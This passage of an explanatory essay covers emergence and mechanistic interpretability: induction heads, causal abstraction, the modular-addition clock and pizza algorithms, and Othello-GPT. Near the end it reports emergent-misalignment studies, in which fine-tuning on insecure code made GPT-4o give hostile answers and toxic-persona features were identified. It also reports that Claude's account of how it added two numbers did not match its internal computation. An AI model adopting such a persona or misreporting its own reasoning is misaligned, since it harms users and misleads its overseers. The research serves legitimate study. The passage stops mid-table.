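Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether a jump reflects a new mechanism. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, review this work and conclude that scoring rules explain some reported jumps but not all. Sharp changes also appear in continuous measures, the loss on individual training examples, and internal activity. By grouping examples whose losses fall together, researchers have found concepts that a network learned abruptly although its overall loss showed nothing unusual.

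The best-understood case concerns induction heads, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and predicts what followed it. After A B C A B, for example, it predicts C. It relies on another head in an earlier layer that records which token came before each token, so a one-layer network can't normally form this mechanism.

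Olsson and colleagues measured how much a network benefits from a long context by comparing its loss on the 500th token with its loss on the 50th. This measure is continuous, so a pass/fail threshold could not create a jump. But it changed sharply between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, when induction heads also formed. The overall loss showed only a small bump.

The timing alone doesn't prove that the new heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the network's design to give a single layer the information it would otherwise need from the earlier head. One-layer networks then learned to use long contexts, which they otherwise never did, and deeper networks learned to do so sooner. This is much stronger evidence for a new mechanism than a benchmark curve, although it concerns one network during training and not a series of increasingly large networks.

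A mechanism can form gradually even when behaviour changes sharply. Barez and colleagues describe later experiments in which many attention heads gradually began to act like induction heads, while their combined effect rose sharply. In a network trained on modular addition, the mechanism also grew while test scores were still flat. For most jumps in large language models' performance, researchers don't yet know whether a new mechanism was responsible.

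Studying the inside of a model may eventually help researchers predict its capabilities, but so far they have nearly always identified a mechanism after training and then traced its development backwards. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) had some success predicting capabilities another way. They trained small models further on the task of interest and measured how extra examples changed the point at which the ability appeared. From this they could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. A later rise in benchmark scores can therefore sometimes be predicted while the scores are still flat.

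### Why a jump is not enough

Krakauer and colleagues argue that the debate about curves misses what scientists in other fields mean by emergence. As Berti and colleagues summarize it, their view is that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Their example of fluid dynamics illustrates why it isn't necessary. It isn't sufficient because a program may do nothing useful until a programmer writes its last missing loop, and the leap in performance then comes only from finishing the program.

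They say the term usually applies when at least some of these conditions hold:

1. Scaling: adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new organisation with a simpler description.
2. Criticality: a system reorganises rapidly as some control variable changes, as at a phase transition, and the result has a new description.
3. Compression: the system uses compressed internal representations to work better or more cheaply.
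4. Novel bases: the system finds a set of basic elements, like an alphabet, that it can combine to represent regularities.
5. Generalisation: capabilities that come from one task help with different tasks.

Scores on three-digit addition can't establish any of the first four. The induction head is a better candidate, because "find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed" is a short description that predicts its behaviour without listing weights. Krakauer and colleagues propose, among other candidates, a language model whose loss fell sharply as it acquired an internal structure for syntax. They find the evidence from Othello-GPT, a network trained on a board game, suggestive but incomplete.

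Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of system. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as crystals, simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour. Nobody designed quartz to produce a voltage when squeezed. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, much of the structure comes from a complex environment, so the researchers want evidence of a mechanism as well as good performance. Emergence is still possible in these systems, and they give flocks of birds as one example.

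Asking for a mechanism is reasonable, but it is less clear why an ability's origin should matter once researchers have found the mechanism. Krakauer and colleagues write that we would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. Yet a trained network can have a simple higher-level description, just as a crystal or an ordinary program can.

### What the machine-learning definition is good for

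Wei and colleagues can reply that their definition addresses a different question, which is whether tests on smaller models are enough to predict what a larger one will be able to do. A developer wants to know this when deciding whether to build the larger model. Researchers can apply the definition without knowing how a network works internally, just as physicists measured sudden changes such as boiling long before they could explain them.

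Researchers can wrongly blame a model's design for a failure that a larger model might overcome. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when it was given one example and tested on whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. But PaLM, which has the same general design and 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance.

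All-or-nothing scores can also be appropriate. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) observes that the dispute depends on what a metric means for mastery of a task, as well as on its mathematical form. For example, a company that sends invoices needs the whole total to be correct, so an invoice is still wrong if a model gets four out of five digits right.

The definition's weakness is that whether an ability counts as emergent depends on which smaller models people have tried. According to Du and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA outperformed GPT-3 on a large set of exam questions because it was trained on more and better-filtered text. Writing out intermediate steps helped models with as few as 40 million parameters do eight-digit addition, after extra training in writing those steps. Wei and colleagues accept that thresholds can move in this way. "Emergent at 13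 billion parameters" therefore describes one family of models and one way of testing them.

Another objection is that larger models may only be better at using examples in the prompt. Sheng Lu and colleagues tested four model families on 22 tasks without such examples and found performance clearly above chance on only two. Berti and colleagues note that much stronger models have appeared since. Even for the older models, the result leaves open how networks learn to use examples, and mechanisms such as induction heads are relevant to that question.

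### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues also argue that even if language models have emergent capabilities, these would not amount to emergent intelligence. A calculator is capable, but it can't see an analogy between two of its functions or adapt one to a new purpose. In their view, intelligence means solving many kinds of problem with few ideas and little energy. The inverse square law is one such idea, because physicists can apply it to gravity, electricity and sound.

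They also point to how quickly people learn from instructions. In one experiment, monkeys and humans learned associations between symbols whose meaning depended on a hidden context. Both could develop, by trial and error, a suitable pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. Humans could also develop it within minutes when someone explained the task. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had shown anything similar in a language model. A prompt can immediately change what a model does, but this doesn't show whether the prompt creates a new internal organisation or selects one that training had already produced.

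Their paper predates the mathematical results obtained with AI in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). A counterexample found with the language model Fable then showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). VP ≠ VNP means that certain calculations need more additions and multiplications than any polynomial in the size of the problem allows.

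These results make the comparison with calculators look much weaker. A calculator carries out procedures that engineers already understand, whereas nobody had solved these problems. The models therefore couldn't have recalled the answers from their training data, which Krakauer and colleagues warn can happen with benchmarks. Krakauer and colleagues also suggest that language models may be most useful for problems that require brute force. But the mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), judged that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the counterexample. And VP ≠ VNP covers infinitely many cases, so nobody could prove it by checking each one.

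The results don't show how many ideas the models used internally, how much computation they needed, or whether they relied on the kind of compressed representation Krakauer and colleagues have in mind. A short proof can come from a long and wasteful search. The results also don't show whether the ability appeared suddenly as models grew, because they don't compare a series of models of different sizes.

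If intelligence is economy of thought, a list of solved problems cannot show that a language model is intelligent without evidence of how the model solved them. Krakauer and colleagues can still say that emergent intelligence in their sense is unproven in language models. But their stronger claim, that there is "little reason to expect" language models to be intelligent, is much harder to defend after 2026.

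## Testing whether a network carries out a higher-level algorithm

Suppose a network can add three numbers, a, b and c. Someone proposes that it first adds a and b, stores their sum, and then adds c. Correct answers can't confirm this, because a network that added b and c first, or looked up every total in a table, would give the same answers. So researchers have to test the proposal inside the network.

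One test is to move the stored sum from one calculation to another. Given (1, 2, 3), the proposed algorithm stores 3 and outputs 6. Given (4, 5, 6), it stores 9 and outputs 15. If we replaced the stored 3 with 9 partway through the first calculation, the algorithm would add 9 to the third number, 3, and output 12.

Researchers then try the same thing on the network. They guess which activations hold the stored sum, record them while the network processes (4, 5, 6), and copy them into the same place while it processes (1, 2, 3). This is called an interchange intervention. If the output becomes 12, the network has behaved like the algorithm. If it stays at 6, those activations don't hold the sum in a form the network uses. If it becomes 15, the activations probably carry information about all three numbers.

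One success is weak evidence. Activations that held b + c would also have produced 12, because the network would have added 5 + 6 to the first number of its original input, 1. The inputs (4, 6, 9) make a better source because the output depends on which sum is copied: 13 for a + b, 15 for a + c, and 16 for b + c. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

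### Two causal models and a map

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the general theory behind this test. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that sets its value from those of other variables. In the detailed model L, the variables are the network's inputs, activations and outputs, and the weights determine the mechanisms. In the simple model H, the variables are a, b, c, the stored sum and the total.

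Two maps connect the models. One, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The other, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every allowed intervention i,

τ(result of running L after i) = result of running H after ω(i)

This resembles the commuting condition for coarse-grainings, but it also covers what happens when somebody interferes with the system. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone doesn't show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. Constructive abstraction, a stricter version, therefore gives each variable its own group of activations. The groups can't overlap, and some activations may belong to none.

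Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a small network built by hand. It receives two pairs of objects and answers yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. In the network, one neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, and both replace negative results with zero. Their activations are equal only when the first two objects are the same. The algorithm's variable "the first pair matches" therefore corresponds to the two neurons together rather than to either one alone.

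### Variables spread over many neurons

Trained networks rarely store each quantity in its own neuron. Suppose two neurons in the adding network each mix the stored sum s with the third number c. The first has activation 0.6s − 0.8c and the second 0.8s + 0.6c. Later layers can still separate s from c, but replacing s while leaving c unchanged requires changing both neurons.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | s | c | Output |
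|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network given (1, 2, 3) | −0.6 | 4.2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Network given (4, 5, 6) | 0.6 | 10.8 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| First run with s from the second | 3.0 | 9.0 | 9 | 3 | 12 |

Copying only neuron 1 from the second run into the first would give 5.76, and copying only neuron 2 would give 15.24. To get 12, a researcher has to work out s and c from the two activations, replace s, and convert the result back into activations. Geometrically, this means rotating the axes so that one of them measures s.

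Real layers can have thousands of neurons, so researchers use distributed alignment search to find the rotation. A program starts with an arbitrary rotation and, keeping the network's weights fixed, adjusts it until interchange interventions have the effects that the algorithm predicts. Researchers then measure accuracy on pairs of inputs that the program did not use. In a network trained on the two-pairs task, earlier work by Geiger and others found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but a rotation revealed them.

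### The stored sum as a cause

An experiment can now refute the claim that the stored sum causes the output, which is a causal claim in Woodward's interventionist sense. Researchers can also test whether the sum matters regardless of how the network produced it. Inputs that begin with 4 and 5, 2 and 7, or 8 and 1 all give a stored sum of 9, possibly with different activations. Copying the sum from any of them into the run on (1, 2, 3) should give 12. The voltage clamp alone could not provide this comparison for neurons.

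Interchange interventions test claims about the algorithmic level, the second of the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis (1982). The computational level describes what a system computes and why, which here is the total of three numbers. The algorithmic level describes the steps and how the system represents the numbers. The implementation level describes the physical machinery. For networks, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) places the multiplications by the weights and the hardware that performs them at this third level, which researchers already know almost completely.

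Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it predicts the network's outputs, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Same behavior, different mechanism* that networks with the same behaviour can differ internally. They trained 30 networks to track whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even, and all 30 were always right. The smallest group of units that reliably carried this information from one run to another contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

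He and colleagues also calculated how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. If a mechanism that makes the claim false would give exactly the same data as the true one, no number of trials is enough. Otherwise, let D be the average information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the most similar one that makes the claim false. An experimenter who accepts a probability α of error then needs at least log(1/α)/D trials on average. With a 5% chance of error and a D of 0.1, that is about 30 trials.

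Researchers tested 223 claims about which attention heads carry an answer in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and established 220 of them. They copied the activity of whole attention heads directly, without using a learned map. A learned map might itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

### When any network fits any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm, given five assumptions:

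1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
4. The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to fit the algorithm's variables.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

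The fifth assumption restricts "any algorithm" to those that give the same answers as the network. Even with this restriction, the adding network could count as starting with a + b, with b + c or with a table.

The adding network also shows roughly why the theorem holds. Because each layer keeps all the information about the input, a complicated map can translate every pattern of activations into a stored sum and a remainder. An interchange intervention combines the sum 9 from one input with the remainder from another. If no ordinary input produces this combination, the map can translate it back into any activations, including some that make the later layers output 12. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The network matches the algorithm perfectly, but only because the map was built to produce the algorithm's answers.

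Sutter and colleagues also trained complicated maps in practice. Their first network had three layers and did the two-pairs task with more than 99% accuracy. With rotations, interchange-intervention accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the comparisons were easier to find in earlier layers. With complicated maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complicated map scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

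The second task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to choose between them. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but complicated maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, yet a map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage of training.

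The theorem doesn't cover these results, because it assumes that the network can do the task. An untrained network has no method of completing the sentences, so the success must come from the map. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the map. For an algorithm that stores the first object and does everything else in one step, accuracy stayed near 50% even with complicated maps. Sutter and colleagues suspect that these maps were still not powerful enough.

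Researchers face the non-linear representation dilemma when they choose which maps to allow between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. If they allow only linear maps, such as rotations, they may miss variables that the network stores in a more complicated way. If they allow any map, finding a match is not evidence that the network carries out the algorithm.

### Putnam's rock

Putnam raised a similar problem in philosophy in 1988. He argued that any ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton, a simple machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Suppose an automaton goes through states A, B, A, B over four seconds. The rock's temperature and vibrations keep changing, so it is in a different physical state each second. If we call its first and third states "A" and its second and fourth "B", the rock goes through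 the same sequence as the automaton. We can match the rock to any other sequence in the same way.

This labelling covers only what the rock actually did. An automaton's rules also specify what it would do from another starting state or after a different input. Chalmers therefore argued that a computer's states must have separate parts, and that the causal relations among the physical parts must mirror those in the program. These requirements exclude Putnam's labels for the rock.

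Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem from Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, because it holds even under the kind of causal requirements that were supposed to block his. The network does give the predicted output after each intervention. In both arguments, though, the map supplies what the system lacks, much as Millhouse's table of translations supplied the chess game in a television's flicker.

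Geiger, Harding and Icard take a relaxed view of the theorem. They hold that a system implements a computation only if the computation is an abstraction of the system, and are inclined to think this condition is also sufficient. They reason that people can use even a strange map to learn how to control the network in terms they understand, which is what an interventionist expects from a causal explanation.

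But control is a low standard for claims about how a network normally works. Anyone who knew which activations produced each output could control even an untrained network, although it would have no algorithm to explain. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for the two-pairs task that compares the first pair and then computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step. It never compares the second pair separately. One can still recover that comparison by checking whether the first comparison agrees with the final answer, so a suitable map matches the circuit to the algorithm that makes both comparisons. They accept that many people would deny that the circuit uses that algorithm.

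### Restricting the map

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps. Later layers can easily read information that is stored linearly, so there is some reason to think networks use it. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, which fits the idea that the maps were detecting something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not formally justify the restriction. Other researchers have trained small networks that store sequences of symbols non-linearly, which a search limited to linear maps would miss.

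Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. In a thought experiment at the start of *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) add a neuron to a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female and has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. But a linear map can combine it with the direction in the model's activity that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Copying this combined variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes "is" to "are", as though the model used gender to choose the verb.

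The added neuron makes the trick obvious, but ordinary models contain similar pairs of directions. *Parasite Features* reports that a linear map made gender control the verb in a billion-parameter language model.

Addition is the more worrying case because the proposed variable was plausible. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens. If a language model does this too, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Researchers using rotations had failed to find a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. A slightly more flexible linear map succeeded. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions of activity that the map relied on, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

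The model therefore hardly needed the supposed carry variable to add. This is strong evidence that the model didn't use it, but not proof, because networks can compensate for a missing part. The model may also carry the one in some non-linear way. The paper concludes that a faithful explanation must match the network under intervention, but that a match doesn't guarantee the explanation is faithful, even with linear maps. It proves that false matches are also possible with rotations, under stricter conditions.

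Researchers could instead allow complicated maps but penalise their complexity. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps became good enough as training went on, so the complexity a map needs reveals something about the network. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can show how much the map could achieve alone. But nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow. Researchers had the same argument about probes, small models trained to read information from a network's activations, and never settled it.

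### Choosing between explanations

Two explanations can both look good even when neither relies on a suspicious map between the network and the algorithm. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two research groups that explained the same network's behaviour on the same task with incompatible mechanisms. The paper proposes judging explanations by virtues that philosophers of science have identified, including accuracy, simplicity, and fruitfulness (success with data that nobody had when the explanation was proposed).

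They also want explanations to be hard to vary. They score an explanation E by

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k measures its complexity. E is hard to vary if no small change would raise its score. Suppose "the network adds a and b first" fits most interchange interventions but fails when b is 7. Someone could add "except when b is 7". This improves the fit but makes the explanation more complex, so it is worthwhile only if it accounts for enough of the data. A map that needs a special rule for every input would score badly if k included the map as well as the algorithm.

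The formula makes the trade-off explicit but does not specify k. It could be the number of things mentioned in an explanation, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures can rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and on what they want to do. Someone who wants to steer a network roughly can tolerate more error than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

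Fruitfulness is the easiest of these virtues to test. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with new names, interchange-intervention accuracy was low. The maps had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find the variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a map is more likely to work on new inputs if it uses the representations the network relies on. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on changed versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

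The new inputs have to differ from the old ones in ways that could reveal a map's faults. The complicated maps did well on unseen examples with familiar names, and the false carry variable passed on held-out sums. But a failure doesn't always count against the map. A child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces may fail with arrows because their algorithm works only for familiar objects. A network's algorithm may be just as limited, so researchers have to say which inputs their explanation is supposed to cover before they test it.

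## Experiments that found higher-level variables inside networks

A network that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can test an explanation of it on all of them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

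The network turned out to add in a way similar to a clock. Clocks add modulo 12. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the hour hand starts 240° from the top, turns another 180°, and ends at 420°, which is the same position as 60°.

### Adding by rotation

The network placed each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, adding 1 moves a number k/113 of the way round. The number a therefore has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The network then combined the coordinates of a and b according to two trigonometric identities:

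cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The results are the coordinates of the sum. Finally, the network gave each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

On a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. The network therefore added up the scores from five main circles. If all five count equally, an answer that is too high by 8 gets these scores:

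| Frequency | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Answer too high by 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The higher-level variable is the position of the sum on the five circles. It takes up ten directions in the network's activity, a sine and a cosine for each circle. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except these ten directions from the last set of neurons, the network's loss fell by half. When they deleted only these ten, the network did worse than guessing. Accuracy stayed the same when they replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas based on a single circle. Such formulas fitted the other 79 neurons less well.

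Once they knew which circles to look for, they could follow the mechanism through training. They had trained the network on 30% of the pairs. It soon got all of these right, but it did badly on the rest until around the 10,000th pass through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and did not use the circles. Over the next 8,000, deleting the circles harmed its answers on the training pairs more and more, so it was gradually switching from memory to rotation. Its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed during this time. Then weight decay, the part of the training procedure that shrinks weights, removed the remaining memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs jumped.

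Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. Their analysis also took a lot of manual work, even though the network was very small and had only one task.

### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) named this method the Clock and reported that similar networks often use a different one, the Pizza. The Pizza method averages the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the average of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and the average of 1 and 1 is at 1. Since 7 and 1 are opposite each other, both averages lie on the same line through the centre, which represents the answer 2. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides, such as 12 and 6, because their average is at the centre. The network has to use other circles for those pairs. Small changes to a network's width or attention could switch it abruptly from one method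 to the other.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the two methods are versions of one algorithm, which would make them a weaker example of multiple realisation (different methods producing one capability) than they first seemed. The proposed algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Each circle similarly narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and only the right answer is in all the groups. In the table, frequency 14 can hardly separate two answers that are 8 apart, but frequency 35 can.

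In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks, including the published examples of a Clock network and a Pizza network. The first-layer neurons in both examples arranged the inputs in nearly the same disc, the shape that the Pizza method predicts. The researchers conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in these networks.

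All sides agree that the networks place numbers on a few circles and that the output scores peak at the right answer, but they disagree about how a network gets from the positions of a and b to the position of their sum. Researchers have had a similar disagreement about networks trained to combine permutations, which *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) cites as a reminder that experts can differ over what a model has learned. In both cases, the researchers had complete access to the weights of a tiny network.

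Large language models also seem to use circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, which is a circle stretched out along a line. Their interventions showed that the helix matters for addition, and they think these models do use the Clock method.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 8B uses one base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums, times of day, and questions such as which month comes six months after August. On Kistler's view, an ability is more than a name for its results if one property explains several different effects. This mechanism appears to do that, so "can add" may name a cause.

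### A board in a model that saw only moves

Othello is played on a board of 64 squares. A player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no description of the board or the rules.

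The network's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because the rate was just 0.02% for a network trained on games that used only three of the four possible openings.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong. Non-linear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that a non-linear probe may have computed the board state itself instead of reading it from the network's activations.

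Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry. Li and colleagues had trained probes to classify each disc as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these probes got up to 99.6% of squares right. The network therefore did represent the board linearly, in terms of whose disc was on each square rather than its colour.

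To test whether the board affects the network's moves, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that one disc appeared to be the other colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, whereas an edit with no effect would have given 2.68. For boards no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg got equally good results by adding a single vector at each layer. Researchers may have to edit several layers because, as *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains, the network builds up the board gradually and uses it at more than one layer.

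The successful edits to Othello-GPT are better evidence than a successful interchange intervention that uses a map trained to make such interventions succeed, like the one behind the false carry variable in Llama. The Othello-GPT probes were trained only to read the board, not to produce the right moves after an edit, so their training did not guarantee that the edits would work.

### A bag of heuristics

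In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues objected that Othello-GPT probably has no general procedure for updating the board, only a large collection of rules for particular squares (a "bag of heuristics"). One neuron, for instance, marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if someone has just played A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules automatically and found short ones that described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well. They then switched off the neurons that respond to one particular pattern that makes a square a legal move. For squares outside the middle of the board, the probability of the move fell by 0.062 on average when it was legal because of that pattern, and by 0.031 when it was legal because of a different one. It fell to less than 1% of its original value in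 7.7% of the first group and 0.8% of the second. The neurons therefore do what the rules describe, but the network usually has other ways to recognise the same move.

The objection is about how the network computes the board state, not whether the board state is a cause. A bank's software could calculate a balance through hundreds of special cases, and the balance would still determine whether a payment went through. But if the special cases don't cover every situation, the balance will sometimes be wrong, or the software may sometimes fail to use it.

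Othello-GPT can bypass its internal board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that in the second half of a game, the network often computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that a simpler method may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board still changed the moves late in the game, so the network seems to use both the board and the simpler method.

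A stricter test is whether the board makes the rest of the game's history irrelevant. If two sequences of moves lead to the same board with the same player to move, the same next moves are legal, so the order of the earlier moves should be what Woodward calls conditionally irrelevant. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that Vafa and colleagues applied this kind of test to networks trained on championship games and on random games. The network trained on championship games failed because it would predict a move after one sequence and reject it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly illegal games if someone replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games did not have this problem.

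Li and colleagues had also used probes to recover about 90% of the board from a network trained on championship games. A probe can therefore find a higher-level variable that has no reliable law of its own in the network.

Cao and colleagues found that even the network trained on random games gives more probability to illegal moves as a game goes on, reaching a total of 7.1% by move 58. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules, such as playing on an occupied square. The researchers have not yet tested whether changing the activity these probes read would make the network play illegal moves.

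### Two routes to a sum and a planned rhyme

Researchers know which variables describe the state of a board game, but nobody has such a list for most of what a large language model does. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied this harder case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, broke its activity into millions of features, and graphed how the features affected one another on a given prompt. They then changed features in the original model to check the graphs.

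For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated the total as somewhere in the low nineties. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which did not appear in the graph.

The mismatch makes sense if the model learned from human text how people explain sums, but had to develop its own method to get sums right. The mismatch also means a model's explanation is weak evidence about which higher-level variables it uses.

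The study's best example of a higher-level cause comes from poetry. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it ended the line in "green", which didn't rhyme. The edits also changed the words leading up to the ending, so the planned word affected the whole line.

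These results cover a small part of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a good graph leaves out much of the computation. The substitute model reproduces the original imperfectly, and the graphs don't explain why attention heads pick out the words they do.

The graphs are also large. Krakauer and colleagues quote the conclusion that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully, and take it as evidence that language models don't do more with less. But a graph's size depends on its variables. A graph of every cell in a glider's path would be huge too, and better variables might shrink the model's graphs. So far, researchers have had to find such variables one behaviour at a time.

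### Narrow training that changes a model's character

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. When asked a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20% of the time. "Emergent" here means only that the change was broad and unexpected.

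Researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code with requests that presented it as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the text was nearly identical in both cases, but the implied intent was different.

Researchers then looked for a variable inside the model that corresponds to this intent. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Wang and colleagues compared models before and after such training, using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features. They found a "toxic persona" feature that predicted and controlled the misalignment. Another group extracted "persona vectors", directions that represent traits such as evil. The distance training moved a model along a direction correlated strongly with how much the model showed that trait afterwards.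 Even training on maths problems with invalid solutions made models more evil by this measure.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested a small group of persona directions that a model already had before the narrow training. Four unrelated kinds of training data all drew on them. The experiments gave these results:

| Change | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Narrow training alone | 27.7% |
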